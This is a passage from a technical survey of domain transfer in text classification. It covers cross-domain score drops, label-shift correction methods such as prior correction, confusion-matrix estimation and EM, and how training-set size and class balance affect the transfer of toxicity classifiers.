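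Within each task, every domain had the same number of training examples, and the classification domains had the same class proportions. Most domains also came from the same or closely related datasets, which limited differences in labelling rules. The drops should therefore mainly reflect changes in the texts. Of the 21 models, the team fine-tuned 12, with up to 737 million parameters each, and prompted the other nine, which were language models.

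RoBERTa-large had these F1 scores on the three tasks closest to text classification:

| Task | Average in-domain | Average cross-domain | Average drop | Worst source drop | Worst target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 95.76 | 92.79 | 2.97 | 13.92 | 19.82 |
| Language inference | 89.29 | 87.81 | 1.48 | 4.83 | 2.89 |
| Aspect-based sentiment | 73.31 | 49.42 | 23.90 | 35.28 | 32.41 |

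The average drop on sentiment was three points, but for one pair of domains the model scored almost 20 points below a model trained on the target domain. The drop was much larger on aspect-based sentiment, probably because the words for a laptop's features have little in common with those for a restaurant's. Aspect-based sentiment also had the smallest training sets, with about 2,000 examples per domain.

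Larger models had smaller drops, especially in classification. More training data raised both in-domain and cross-domain scores in classification and reduced the worst drops, but left the average drop about the same.

The average drop depends heavily on which corpora are compared. On sentiment, RoBERTa-base, the smaller version, dropped an average of 3.5 points in this study and 10.8 in the 2026 table by Harkare and colleagues. Both teams used 10,000 training texts per domain, but five of the six sentiment domains in this study were categories of Amazon products, whereas the later study combined reviews from different websites with tweets.

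### How often a large source drop reflects a harder target

Calderon and colleagues conclude that a large source drop often comes from moving to a harder domain. Their argument starts from how much the two drops vary. In a complete table, the in-domain scores have the same variance whether one lists them by source or by target, so the variances of the drops differ only through their covariances with the cross-domain score:

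Var(source drop) − Var(target drop) = 2 · [Cov(T→T, S→T) − Cov(S→S, S→T)]

The source drop thus varies more than the target drop if and only if the cross-domain score follows the target's in-domain score more closely than the source's. Calderon and colleagues found this pattern in all seven tasks. In language inference, the cross-domain score had a correlation of 0.82 with the target's in-domain score and −0.28 with the source's, so a model's score on a new genre depended mostly on how hard that genre was.

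The next step is to ask how much of the variation in each drop the in-domain difference can explain. These are the averages for fine-tuned models:

| Task | Share of variation in source drop | Share of variation in target drop |
|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 83% | 6% |
| Sentiment | 34% | 8% |
| Aspect-based sentiment | 27% | 12% |

The conclusion clearly holds for language inference but is much weaker for the two sentiment tasks, where models lost the most. The percentages also partly reflect arithmetic. The source drop is the sum of the target drop and the in-domain difference, so if the target drop is nearly constant, the in-domain difference must explain almost all of the variation in the source drop. Calderon and colleagues note that this would be true even if the constant target drop were large.

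Their criticism of challenge sets is more convincing. Researchers build these test sets from especially difficult examples, usually without a matching training set. Reporting only the source drop on such sets exaggerates how badly models transfer. So does reporting only the moves to tweets in the BERT table, where the source drop of 24.0 is more than twice the overall average.

### Comparison with prompted language models

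For the language models, Calderon and colleagues used three domains per task, 200 test examples per domain and four labelled examples in each prompt. The fine-tuned models in this table are the ones that scored best on validation data from the source:

| Task | Fine-tuned: in-domain / cross-domain | GPT-4: in-domain / cross-domain | GPT-3.5: in-domain / cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 95.5 / 91.7 | 95.2 / 94.7 | 92.1 / 92.9 |
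| Language inference | 91.0 / 89.0 | 87.0 / 86.0 | 72.9 / 71.7 |
| Aspect-based sentiment | 74.4 / 47.2 | 51.0 / 47.9 | 52.7 / 51.9 |

On sentiment, GPT-4 nearly matched the fine-tuned model in-domain and beat it by 3 points across domains. On aspect-based sentiment, GPT-4 dropped only 3 points, compared with 27 for the fine-tuned model, mainly because its in-domain score was so low. A classifier that guesses at random has no drop at all, so a drop is only informative alongside the scores.

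These language models date from 2023, and current ones are much stronger. The advantage of prompting across domains has probably grown since, but the 2026 comparisons described earlier can't confirm this because they mostly involve fine-tuned models in their own domain. Fine-tuning a larger model does not remove the problem. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) fine-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to answer user prompts. Across 192 changes of period, region or user group, these models lost an average of 73% of comparisons with models trained on the target.

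### Transfer from A to B and from B to A

Results can differ greatly depending on which of two corpora is used for training and which for testing. *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models* (Naranbat, Mohammadi Ziabari and colleagues, 2025) reports on classifiers trained to recognise moral language in tweets and Reddit comments. The labels were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and non-moral, and a text could have several. The main metric was micro F1, which adds up the right and wrong decisions for all labels before calculating one F1 score, so common labels dominate it.

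DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, scored 77.2 in-domain on Twitter and 68.7 on Reddit. It scored 62.3 when trained on Twitter and tested on Reddit, and 67.2 in the other direction. Which move is worse depends on the in-domain score used for comparison. Naranbat and colleagues emphasise the source drop, measured from the in-domain score on the training domain, which is 14.9 for the move from Twitter and 1.5 for the move from Reddit. The target drop, measured from the in-domain score on the test domain, is 6.4 for the move from Twitter and 10.0 for the move from Reddit.

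To see how the order can reverse, let A be Twitter and B Reddit, and subtract the drop from B to A from the drop from A to B:

source drops: [(A→A) − (B→B)] + [(B→A) − (A→B)] = 8.5 + 4.9 = 13.4
target drops: −[(A→A) − (B→B)] + [(B→A) − (A→B)] = −8.5 + 4.9 = −3.6

When the two directions of transfer are compared, the gap between the in-domain scores affects the source drop and the target drop with opposite signs. Whenever that gap is larger than the gap between the cross-domain scores, the source drop will be larger in one direction and the target drop will be larger in the other.

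Macro F1 shows that DistilBERT transfers worse from Twitter to Reddit than from Reddit to Twitter. Its F1 averaged over the five labels is 62.4 in-domain on Twitter and 53.4 in-domain on Reddit, but 21.2 from Twitter to Reddit and 45.4 from Reddit to Twitter. The target drops are therefore about 32 and 17 points. On Reddit, the Twitter model found 98% of the non-moral comments but only 1% to 5% of those with each moral label. This failure was not visible in micro F1 because most comments are non-moral.

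It is less clear why the Twitter model failed so badly. The label "care" may not cover the same texts in both corpora, for example, because only the Twitter corpus has a separate label for harm. Naranbat and colleagues also used a single seed, and they trained the cross-domain models on the whole source corpus but the in-domain models on only 80% of it. These flaws could shift the drops by a few points but are unlikely to explain a macro F1 of 21.

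*When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) reports an even more extreme case in Urdu fake news detection, where transfer between two corpora gave an F1 of 77.1 in one direction and 0.5 in the other.

### Whether success on one new corpus predicts success on another

Boglioni and colleagues tested whether a classifier that does well on one unfamiliar corpus has learned the task in a general way. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 models, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, on up to 128 examples from SNLI or MNLI. They then tested each model on the other corpus and on six more language inference test sets, three of them designed to expose weaknesses.

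A simple correlation between test sets would not be very informative. As fine-tuning progresses, a model gets better at the task, and most of its scores rise together. Boglioni and colleagues therefore held the in-domain score constant. They measured all scores at several points during fine-tuning and fitted a curve that predicts the score on each new test set from the in-domain score. They then took the residual, which is the actual score minus the prediction:

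residual on test set d at time t = score on d at time t − predicted score on d at time t

For example, if the in-domain score at some point predicts 70 on one test set and 60 on another, and the model scores 74 and 57, the residuals are +4 and −3. The last step was to correlate the residuals to see whether a model that does better than expected on one test set also does so on the other.

The correlations between test sets followed no general pattern. Two test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and the correlations did not become stronger in larger models. The raw scores also differed widely between test sets. OPT-30B, trained on SNLI, scored 86.0 on MNLI but 49.7 on PAWS, a test set with deceptively similar sentences, where guessing would score 50.

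Some of this inconsistency is probably noise. The OPT models stayed close to 50 on several test sets, and when a model is guessing, its residuals are mostly random. Each setting also had only three training runs. The study covers one task and no BERT-type encoders. Even so, the inconsistency is a good reason not to trust a robustness claim based on a single new corpus.

### Designing a transfer experiment

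The ranking of models can also depend on the target domain. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) trained BERT and RoBERTa on one corpus to detect AI-written text, then tested them on five new domains. On Wikipedia text, BERT had a balanced accuracy of 87.4 and RoBERTa 68.9. On scientific preprints, RoBERTa led by 92.3 to 69.4. Testing on only one of these two domains would have shown a clear winner, but the averages over all five were 79.6 and 77.9. An experiment should therefore include several target domains and report the score on each.

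Training sets should be the same size. If the target corpus has 100,000 labelled texts and the source has 5,000, a model trained on the target will have an advantage that has nothing to do with domain, and the target drop will be too large. Training on only 5,000 of the target texts removes this advantage. It also helps to equalise class proportions, as Calderon and colleagues did. In their question answering task, they also tried letting the share of unanswerable questions vary between domains, from 5% to 40%. RoBERTa-large's average drop stayed below half a point, but its worst source drop rose from 6.0 to 13.7.

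Using several random seeds is more important when testing across domains than within one. Harkare and colleagues trained RoBERTa on all three review corpora with four existing methods for improving transfer. Over eight seeds, the standard deviation of F1 was at most 0.4 points on the source domains but between 2.1 and 3.6 points on tweets. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. Comparing averages over eight seeds reduces it to 1.5 points.

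Duplicate texts distort the drops in different ways, depending on where they are:

- Copies shared by the source's training set and the target's test set raise the cross-domain score and make both drops too small.
- Copies shared by the target's own training and test sets raise its in-domain score and make the target drop too large.
- Copies shared by the source's own training and test sets make the source drop too large.

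Duplicates can come from reposts or from the format of the data. The Twitter corpus in the moral language study contains 128,454 annotations of 33,687 tweets. Randomly splitting the annotations would put many tweets in both the training and the test set, so the data has to be split by tweet. Overlap between the test set and the pretraining data is harder to rule out. Boglioni and colleagues looked for signs that their models had seen the test sets, but the results were mostly inconclusive.

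Finally, the experimenter should choose the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the final version of the model using source data only. Calderon and colleagues chose settings by the score on the source's validation set, and found that average scores settled within a few passes while the lowest cross-domain score continued to fluctuate considerably. Picking the version that does best on the target would mean reporting a lucky fluctuation as a result. It would also require target labels, and a cross-domain score is supposed to come from a model chosen without them. The reference model, which is trained on the target, may use the target's validation set.

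### Targets without training labels

Measuring the target drop requires enough labelled target texts to train a model, and often there are only enough for a test. Büyüköz (2020), in *Analyzing the Generalizability of Deep Contextualized Language Representations for Text Classification*, trained classifiers to recognise reports of protests in Indian news and tested them on Chinese news, for which there was only a test set. A lower score on the Chinese news could mean poor transfer or harder articles, and the source drop doesn't show which. We can still compare the models, since they were all tested on the same articles. DistilBERT did significantly better on the Chinese news than ELMo, an older language model.

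When the labelled target corpus is small, cross-validation can be used to estimate the target drop. With 1,000 target texts, one can train on 800 and test on the other 200, and repeat this five times so that every text is tested once. The source model should also train on 800 texts. The estimate applies to that training size, and the drop may be different for a classifier trained on 50,000 source examples.

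Without target labels, even the cross-domain score is unknown. A few hundred labelled target texts are enough to estimate that score and the source drop roughly, but not to show how much of the drop comes from the target domain being harder.

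## When class frequencies change between training and use

Changed class frequencies are the only cause of a drop that a user can sometimes correct without target labels. Suppose a toxicity classifier is trained on a corpus in which half the comments are toxic, then used on a website where only 5% are. If toxic and normal comments each look the same on the website as in the corpus, which is called label shift, the classifier's probabilities are wrong in a predictable way, and a simple rescaling corrects them. The user can estimate the new prevalence needed for this rescaling from the classifier's outputs on unlabelled website comments. But if the comments within each class differ too, that estimate can be far off.

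### How a classifier absorbs prevalence

Fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy, and the expected cross-entropy is lowest when the classifier's output for a text x equals p_S(toxic|x), the probability that x is toxic in the source. By Bayes' rule, this probability depends on the source prevalence π_S. With two classes, the logarithm of the odds splits into two terms:

ln [p_S(toxic|x) / p_S(normal|x)] = ln [p(x|toxic) / p(x|normal)] + ln [π_S / (1 − π_S)]

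The log-odds that a comment is toxic are the sum of two terms. The first compares how typical the text is of each class. The second depends only on how common each class is, and the classifier learns it from the training corpus. It is 0 if half of the corpus is toxic and −2.94 if 5% is. If a classifier is trained on a balanced corpus and used on a website where 5% of comments are toxic, its log-odds are therefore 2.94 too high for every comment, however well it separates the classes.

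A change in class frequencies also makes the usual decision rule wrong. Choosing the class with a probability above 0.5 gives the highest accuracy only if the probabilities are accurate for the texts being classified.

### Rescaling the probabilities

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, set out the correction in 2002. Bayes' rule holds in both domains:

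p_S(x|k) = p_S(k|x) · p_S(x) / p_S(k)
p_T(x|k) = p_T(k|x) · p_T(x) / p_T(k)

Under label shift the two left-hand sides are equal. Setting the right-hand sides equal and solving for the target probability gives:

p_T(k|x) = [p_S(x) / p_T(x)] · [p_T(k) / p_S(k)] · p_S(k|x)

The first factor is the same for all classes. Since the probabilities of the classes must sum to one, we can drop this factor and divide by the total instead. If w_k = p_T(k) / p_S(k) is the ratio of new to old prevalence, then:

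p_T(k|x) = w_k · p_S(k|x) / Σ_j w_j · p_S(j|x)

This is prior correction. It needs no retraining, only the classifier's output and the two prevalences.

When the share of toxic comments goes from 50% to 5%, w is 0.05/0.50 = 0.1 for toxic and 0.95/0.50 = 1.9 for normal. Take the comment "Stop deleting my edits, you clown", which had a toxic probability of 0.77. Its corrected probability is 0.077 / (0.077 + 0.437) = 0.15, so the better guess is now "normal". A corrected probability of 0.5 corresponds to an original probability of

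w_normal / (w_toxic + w_normal) = 1.9 / 2.0 = 0.95

One can therefore keep the outputs unchanged and raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95. If toxic texts become more common, the threshold falls instead. For example, it falls from 0.5 to 0.15 for a classifier trained on the Wikipedia comments (9.6% toxic) and used on the Founta tweets (37% abusive or hateful), assuming that only prevalence differs.

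### The best threshold for accuracy and for F1

A threshold of 0.95 gives the highest accuracy on the website, but not the highest F1. F1 for the toxic class is

F1_toxic = 2 · correctly flagged / (all flagged + all toxic)

Flagging one more comment, with a corrected probability p of being toxic, adds 2p on average to F1's numerator and 1 to its denominator. This raises F1 only if p is greater than half the current F1, whereas it raises accuracy only if p is greater than 0.5. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, showed that with calibrated probabilities the best threshold is half the best achievable F1. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the same condition by setting the derivative of F1 to zero. Since F1 is at most 1, this threshold is never above 0.5. If a classifier cannot separate the classes at all, the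 rule leads to flagging every text.

The next table applies this to the classifier with a recall of 0.90 on both classes at the original threshold. It assumes that 5% of comments are toxic and that the log-odds are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in each class.

| Threshold on original probability | Same threshold after correction | Recall (toxic / normal) | Accuracy | F1 toxic | Macro F1 |
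|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.474 | 0.709 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.970 | 0.652 | 0.818 |
| 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.65 / 0.98 | 0.968 | 0.674 | 0.829 |

This classifier loses 0.191 in macro F1 when prevalence falls from 50% to 5%. A better threshold recovers about 0.12, but no threshold can recover the remaining 0.07, which is lost because the class is rarer. The threshold that is best for F1 also lowers macro recall from 0.90 to 0.82, so the right threshold depends on the metric.

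One can find the threshold by reweighting held-out source texts to the new prevalence and trying each value. The same method works for macro F1. In this example, the best threshold for macro F1 is almost the same as for F1_toxic because the F1 of the normal class hardly changes.

### Estimating the new prevalence from the confusion matrix

Both the correction and the threshold require the target prevalence, and counting the flagged comments does not give it. The example classifier, at its original threshold, flags 90% of the toxic comments and 10% of the normal ones. If 5% of comments are toxic, it flags 14% of all comments. The confusion-matrix method reverses this calculation:

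flagged share = R_toxic · π + (1 − R_normal) · (1 − π)

π = (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05

The recalls come from held-out source texts, and the flagged share comes from unlabelled target texts.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call their version for any number of classes black-box shift estimation. Let C_ij be the share of held-out source texts that belong to class j and that the classifier labels i, and let μ_i be the share of target texts that it labels i. Then μ = C · w, and inverting the matrix C gives the prevalence ratios w. For the example:

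0.45 · w_toxic + 0.05 · w_normal = 0.14
0.05 · w_toxic + 0.45 · w_normal = 0.86

The solution is w_toxic = 0.1 and w_normal = 1.9, the same ratios as before. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, traces the estimator to a 2008 method called adjusted classify and count, and Lipton and colleagues acknowledge a 1966 forerunner in epidemiology. Their main contribution was to prove that the estimates converge to the true values and to bound the error.

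The proof requires three assumptions. The texts within each class must have the same distribution in both domains, so that the classifier's recall on each class stays the same. Every class in the target must also occur in the source. Finally, C must be invertible. With two classes, this means that the classifier flags toxic texts at a different rate from normal ones.

The estimate does not require an accurate classifier or well-calibrated probabilities, but a weak classifier makes it noisy. If recall is 0.55 on both classes, the denominator above falls from 0.80 to 0.10, and a one-point error in the flagged share becomes a ten-point error in the prevalence. Under the same assumptions, the shares of predicted labels change if and only if the prevalence does, so Lipton and colleagues detect label shift by comparing the classifier's predictions on source and target texts.

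### Estimating it by expectation-maximisation

The method that Saerens and colleagues introduced uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its decisions. It is a case of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure that alternates between guessing the hidden labels and re-estimating the unknown quantity:

1. Start with the source prevalence as the guess.
2. Apply prior correction to every target text, using the current guess as the new prevalence.
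3. Average the corrected probabilities over all target texts, and use the average as the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the example classifier outputs a toxic probability of either 0.9 or 0.1. Out of 1,000 target comments, 140 get 0.9 and 860 get 0.1.

In the first round the guess is 0.50, so the correction changes nothing. The average is (140 · 0.9 + 860 · 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.212.

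In the second round the ratios are 0.212/0.5 = 0.424 for toxic and 0.788/0.5 = 1.576 for normal. The 0.9 becomes 0.382 / (0.382 + 0.158) = 0.708, and the 0.1 becomes 0.029. The new average is 0.124.

The third round gives 0.092, the tenth gives 0.053, and the estimate settles at 0.05, the same value the confusion matrix gave. Each round makes the unlabelled texts more probable under the estimated mix of classes, so the method is a form of maximum likelihood estimation.

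At the end, the 140 flagged comments have a corrected probability of 0.32, which equals the classifier's precision at this prevalence. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would flag nothing, and its macro F1 would fall from 0.709 to 0.487. With the F1 threshold of 0.474/2 = 0.237, it would still flag all 140. Prior correction can therefore lower macro F1 if one keeps the threshold meant for accuracy.

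Saerens and colleagues compared the two methods on three medical datasets. They trained small neural networks on 50 cases from each of two classes, then tested them where the first class made up 20% of cases:

| Dataset | Estimated prevalence (EM / confusion matrix) | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy after EM / confusion matrix | Accuracy with true prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% / 31.3% | 67.4 | 76.3 / 74.4 | 78.3 |
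| Breast cancer | 18.0% / 26.2% | 91.3 | 92.0 / 92.1 | 92.6 |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% / 21.5% | 68.0 | 75.7 / 75.5 | 79.1 |

EM estimated the prevalence better than the other method on two of the three datasets, but the accuracies were mostly similar. Both methods came within about four points of the accuracy obtained with the true prevalence. The correction did little harm when the prevalence had not changed, with EM lowering accuracy from 87.0 to 86.9 on artificial data. To avoid this loss, Saerens and colleagues suggest first using a likelihood ratio test to check whether the prevalence has changed.

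### Why EM needs calibrated probabilities

Like the confusion-matrix method, EM assumes that the distribution of texts within each class stays the same, and it needs enough target texts to average over. EM also needs the classifier's outputs to be close to the true source probabilities, which the confusion-matrix method does not require. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes EM as maximum likelihood with the classifier's outputs in place of those probabilities.

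Neural networks are typically overconfident, which can make EM's estimate less accurate. Suppose the example classifier output 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, but was still right only 90% of the time. EM would then settle at 13.3%, close to the raw count of 14%. The confusion-matrix method would still give 5%, because the classifier's decisions and recalls would be the same.

The usual remedy is to recalibrate on held-out source texts first. Temperature scaling divides all of the classifier's scores by one number, chosen to make its probabilities match the observed frequencies. A bias-corrected version also adds a constant for each class. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) report in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* that EM with bias-corrected calibration has consistently outperformed the confusion-matrix methods. They add that EM needs correct probabilities for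 every class, not only the predicted one. Their own method, which has a weaker calibration requirement, starts from the most confident predictions and updates the prevalence one example at a time. It beat EM on two image datasets, but they did not test it on text.

A classifier calibrated on the source still needs prior correction. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, point out that a classifier generally can't be well calibrated for two samples with different prevalences. Both steps are therefore needed, first calibration for the source and then correction for the target.

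### A test with a modern encoder

The 2002 experiments used tiny networks and numerical data. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) studied changed class frequencies with DeBERTa-v3-large, a newer relative of BERT, fine-tuned separately on five text datasets. Two contain requests to digital assistants, and the others contain financial news, hateful and offensive posts, and questions sorted by type. The researchers compared the fine-tuned models with zero-shot models (those with no training on the task), including the commercial model Jev.

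To create each shifted test set, researchers in one study drew new class frequencies at random around those of the training data, then resampled the test texts to match, which produces pure label shift. They also set each model's confidence threshold to accept 80% of the development texts, as a company might if it sent uncertain cases to a person.

Averaged over 200 moderately shifted test sets, DeBERTa's error rate among accepted texts changed by at most 0.3 points on any dataset. Jev's rose from 20.5% to 20.9% on financial news and from 3.1% to 3.9% on question types. The difference between the two models was much larger than the effect of the shift. On financial news, DeBERTa's error rate at its threshold was 7.9%.

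The average hides some variation. The random class frequencies were centred on the training frequencies, so more errors on one test set can cancel out fewer on another. Iqbal and colleagues also compared how much each model's calibration error grew. Averaged over 2,000 shifts, Jev's grew by at most one point more than DeBERTa's on every dataset, but the difference had a standard deviation across shifts of 5.4 points on financial news and 7.4 on hateful posts.

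These tests measure calibration and the risk at a confidence threshold, not macro F1. Macro F1 can fall when only prevalence changes, even if the error rate stays the same. The study is good evidence that moderate label shift leaves a fine-tuned encoder's confidence about as reliable as before, but not that cross-domain macro F1 stays stable when prevalence changes.

The results also suggest that calibration often matters more than prior correction. On hateful posts, EM alone reduced Jev's average calibration error under shift from 27.1 to 25.4 points. Bias-corrected temperature scaling followed by EM reduced it to 7.1 points, using labelled texts from the unshifted data.

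A zero-shot model has no training prevalence to put into the EM formula, so Iqbal and colleagues used its average output on unlabelled development texts. When they used the true class frequencies instead, EM made calibration worse for every zero-shot model on financial news and hateful posts. The old prevalence in the formula must match the prevalence that the model's outputs reflect. This also matters for fine-tuned classifiers, because class weighting during training changes the prevalence that their outputs reflect.

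### When the texts within each class change too

Real changes of domain are rarely pure label shift, and it is impossible to tell from the unlabelled outputs alone whether they are. In the earlier example, 140 comments had a probability of 0.9 and 860 had a probability of 0.1. Under label shift, the prevalence is 5%. Under covariate shift, each text keeps its probability of being toxic, so the original outputs are still correct and the prevalence is their average, 21.2%. Prior correction would then replace correct probabilities with wrong ones. Choosing between these estimates, which differ by a factor of about four, requires knowing how the domains differ.

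A third possibility is that the classifier makes more mistakes in the new domain. Suppose that 5% of comments are toxic but unfamiliar topics lower the recall on normal comments from 0.90 to 0.80. The flagged share is then 0.045 + 0.190 = 23.5%, and the confusion-matrix method, still using the old recalls, estimates a prevalence of 16.9%. The corrected threshold would be 0.83 instead of 0.95, and many of the new false alarms would remain. If the new texts were easier, the flagged share could fall below 10% and the estimate would be negative, so the user would at least know that something is wrong.

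González and colleagues tested six prevalence estimators under several kinds of simulated shift. Many that worked well under label shift did not work well under the other kinds, and none was robust to all of them. The researchers also observe that the central assumption, that the distribution of texts within each class stays the same, is hard to satisfy or verify in practice.

There is no equally simple method for covariate shift. Under label shift, the assumption still holds after replacing each text with the classifier's output, so a small confusion matrix is enough. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) concludes that this kind of simplification generally does not work under covariate shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) examines a broader assumption that covers both types of shift, in which the ratio of target to source probability is a function of the text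 times a function of the label. It extends the EM method to estimate the function of the label.

The largest test of the correction under mixed shifts is by Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*. They took 14 datasets whose domains already differ within each class, and resampled the targets to change the class frequencies as well, which gave 560 pairs of source and target. They estimated the new prevalence with a variant of the confusion-matrix method that keeps the ratios from straying too far from 1. These are accuracies for classifiers trained only on the source, averaged over the shifts:

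| Dataset | What changes within each class | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments (toxicity) | Comments on different articles | 86.8 | 89.1 |
| FMoW | Satellite images from later years | 69.0 | 70.3 |
| Office-Home | Product photos to art, clip art and other photos | 59.4 | 57.9 |
| DomainNet | Photos to paintings, sketches and clip art | 50.5 | 48.2 |
| VisDA | Synthetic images to real photos | 53.4 | 52.1 |

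The correction improved DistilBERT by 2.3 points on CivilComments, the only text dataset. The average gain across all 11 image datasets was 0.1 points, and accuracy fell on the three where image style changes most obviously, probably because a confusion matrix measured on photos is a poor guide to errors on sketches. The comments in CivilComments all come from the same collection, so their domains differ only mildly. A move from Wikipedia to Twitter also changes topics, style and labelling rules, so the gain could be smaller or negative.

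Garg and colleagues also tested domain adaptation methods, which use unlabelled target texts or images during training. These often did worse than ordinary training on the source when class frequencies changed severely. Adding two steps usually fixed this. The first balances the classes during training, using the classifier's guesses as labels for the target data, and the second applies prior correction afterwards. On CivilComments, however, the three methods tested with both steps reached only 88.6 to 88.9, slightly less than ordinary training with prior correction alone.

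When target labels are available, prior correction can help identify why a classifier's score dropped. Researchers can compare the original classifier's macro F1 with its macro F1 after correction using the true target prevalence, choosing the threshold on reweighted source texts in both cases. A large gain means the classifier's old threshold was a major part of the problem. If correction helps with the true prevalence but not with the estimated prevalence, the texts within the classes have probably changed as well.

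In practice, labelling a small random sample of target texts is often safer than relying on an estimate from unlabelled ones. With 200 labelled comments and a prevalence of 5%, the 95% margin of error is about three percentage points, whatever kind of shift has occurred. The sample would contain only about ten toxic comments, too few to measure recall on that class, but the 190 or so normal comments are enough to detect a doubling of the false alarm rate from 10% to 20%, the kind of change that led the confusion-matrix method to estimate a prevalence of 16.9%.

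## How the size and class balance of the training corpus affect transfer

Experiments that subsample a single corpus suggest that labeling more examples from the same source stops raising a classifier's cross-domain scores fairly early. Changing the class ratio mostly trades recall on one class for recall on the other, much as changing the decision threshold would. Collecting texts from additional sources may help more, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears.

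### Why published corpora confound size and balance

Abuse is rare, so labeling random comments tends to produce a large corpus of mostly normal text, while searching for slurs yields more abuse from fewer texts. The Wikipedia corpus has about 160,000 comments, 9.6% of them toxic, while one popular corpus of about 25,000 tweets is 83% hateful or offensive. Large corpora also often cover more topics. If classifiers trained on two such corpora transfer differently, the reason could be size, class balance or range of topics.

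Subsampling one corpus removes much of this ambiguity. It can't remove all of it, because two numbers, the count of toxic texts n₁ and the count of normal texts n₀, determine everything else:

total size = n₁ + n₀
class ratio = n₀ / n₁

Changing the ratio therefore always changes either the total size or the number of toxic texts. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko kept the toxic texts and varied the normal ones. Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024), in *DefVerify*, did the reverse. Both teams also varied the size at a fixed ratio:

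| Experiment | Toxic or hateful texts | Normal texts |
|---|---|---|
| Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, ratio | 15,362 | about 15,000 to 144,000 |
| Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, size | 5,000 or 15,000 | 5,000 or 15,000 |
| Khurana and colleagues, ratio | 17,740 or 1,687 | 15,184 |
| Khurana and colleagues, size | 17,740 or 7,537 | 15,184 or 6,463 |

### Subsampling the Wikipedia comments

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko fine-tuned BERT on the Wikipedia comments and tested it on 53,851 normal and 37,521 offensive tweets. The normal, abusive and hateful tweets came from the Founta corpus, and the sexist and racist ones from a corpus by Waseem and Hovy. After training on all the comments, the classifier recognised 96% of the normal tweets and 94% of the abusive ones, but only 62% of the hateful, 35% of the racist and 26% of the sexist tweets.

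In the ratio experiment, the training set always included every toxic comment, plus a random sample of normal comments that grew from one per toxic comment to about nine, the ratio in the full corpus. As the sample grew, the classifier recognised more of the normal tweets but fewer in every offensive class, with a small loss for abusive tweets and large losses for hateful, racist and sexist ones. Yet macro F1 on the tweets was nearly the same with the balanced training set (89.6) as with the full corpus (89.9).

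Macro F1 can hide such a trade-off because 41% of the test tweets are offensive. The full-corpus classifier recognised about 80% of offensive tweets and 96% of normal ones, which gives a macro F1 of 88.8. A hypothetical second classifier that recognised 88% and 91% would score almost the same, at 89.4. If only 3% of tweets were offensive, the first classifier would score 74.7 and the second 65.9, and the second would be clearly worse for a moderator who has to read every flagged tweet. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko therefore recommend evaluating each class separately.

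This trade-off would be expected if the class ratio changed only the prevalence that the classifier learns from its training data. Reducing the number of normal comments per toxic comment from 9.4 to 1 would then raise the log-odds of "toxic" by ln 9.4 = 2.24 for every text. Lowering the full-corpus classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.096 would have the same effect without discarding 129,000 comments. This would also explain why the abusive tweets were affected least. Most of them probably had toxic probabilities far above both thresholds, whereas many hateful and sexist tweets fell between the two.

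For the size experiment, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko drew balanced training sets of 10,000 and 30,000 comments, five of each size. The average accuracy on each class of tweets was the same for both sizes. In the ratio experiment, the total size rose from about 30,000 to 160,000 along with the ratio, so either could have caused the trade-off. The size experiment suggests that the ratio is the likelier cause, but it compared only two sizes, and even the smaller sets had 5,000 toxic comments each.

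### When the rare class becomes too small

Khurana and colleagues trained fBERT, a version of BERT for offensive language, on a corpus of about 41,000 examples that people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers. Cutting the training set from about 33,000 to 14,000 examples, with the same ratio of hateful to normal ones, lowered the scores only slightly, both on that corpus and on other hate speech corpora. Keeping all the normal examples but only 1,687 hateful ones clearly lowered the cross-domain scores, even though this training set, at about 17,000 examples, was larger than the 14,000-example one.

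Khurana and colleagues conclude that a classifier needs many hateful examples. That may be right, but two explanations fit the result. With only 1,687 hateful examples, the classifier may not have seen enough kinds of hate. Or it may have recognised hate about as well as before but rarely predicted it, because the change in class ratio lowers the log-odds of "hateful" by about 2.35. If scores recovered after training on 1,687 hateful and about 1,440 normal examples, that would show that the ratio was the problem and that a lower threshold for predicting "hateful" would have been enough.

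A second study shows that a classifier can fail completely on a class with few training examples. In *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023) trained four transformers to name the group that a tweet attacks. With 21 training tweets about disability, all four had an F1 of zero on that class. When trained on several corpora combined, which contained 1,438 such tweets before the test set was split off, they had an F1 between 73.9 and 75.5 on it. Some of this gain came from having training and test tweets from the same corpora, but 21 tweets are too few to represent attacks on disabled people, whichever corpus they come from.

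### BERT across four abuse corpora

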